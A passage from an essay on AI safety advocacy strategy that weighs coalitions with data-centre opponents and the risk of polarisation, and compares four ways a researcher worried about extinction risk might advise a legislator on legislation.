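The fight over data centres shows how this could happen. Residents angry about their electricity bills might join safety campaigners to block a project. The company could then offer to build its own power station, or move to another state. Either would satisfy the residents, who would stop campaigning, but the company would still train the same model. If one political party had meanwhile adopted the cause, the other might start opposing safety tests it had previously supported.

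Supporters of a movement have answered parts of this. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that safety organisations have hardly tried to talk to the wider public, so they can't know that it wouldn't work. Segerie says AI policy is already partisan. *The current AI strategic landscape* also raises concerns about polarisation, but proposes that conservatives and progressives campaign separately in their own words, without pretending to share each other's politics.

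Leicht's warning is persuasive about researchers trying to create and direct a movement, but less useful as advice about movements that already exist. Hundreds of groups are fighting data centres whether or not safety researchers approve, and legislators will respond to them. A researcher can give those groups accurate information and support the demands she agrees with, but she shouldn't expect them to adopt her own.

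### What she would tell the legislator

Suppose the researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%. The table shows how she might answer under each course.

| Course | What law should we pass? |
|---|---|
| Lead | "I think there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill everyone. Stop companies from building superintelligence until they can show that it's safe." |
| Defer | "I think the chance is one in ten, and I can show you why. Ask people who know about licensing and treaties what they would do if I'm right." |
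| Start with present harms | "Chatbots have endangered children. Make companies test their models before release, and let outsiders check the results." |
| Share | "Parents, unions and safety researchers all want independent audits and incident reports. We disagree about a pause." |

The legislator learns exactly what the researcher believes from the first answer, but he may trust her proposal for a ban as much as her knowledge of models. The third answer is the easiest for him to repeat to voters, but he wouldn't learn from it that she fears extinction. He learns from the fourth which law might pass, but not whether it would be enough.

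She can combine most of the second answer with parts of the others. She can say plainly how worried she is, send him to specialists for the law, and ask them to take her estimate as given. She can also mention the coalition's list as something he could support now. Soares suggests something similar for talking to a senator who isn't convinced. He recommends stating your belief, offering to explain it in detail, and working together wherever your interests overlap.

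The legislator may offer the researcher something smaller than she came for, such as a bill on chatbots and children that is coming up for a vote that week. If she thinks it is a good bill, she can support it, but she should also tell him that it won't do much about the danger she came to discuss.
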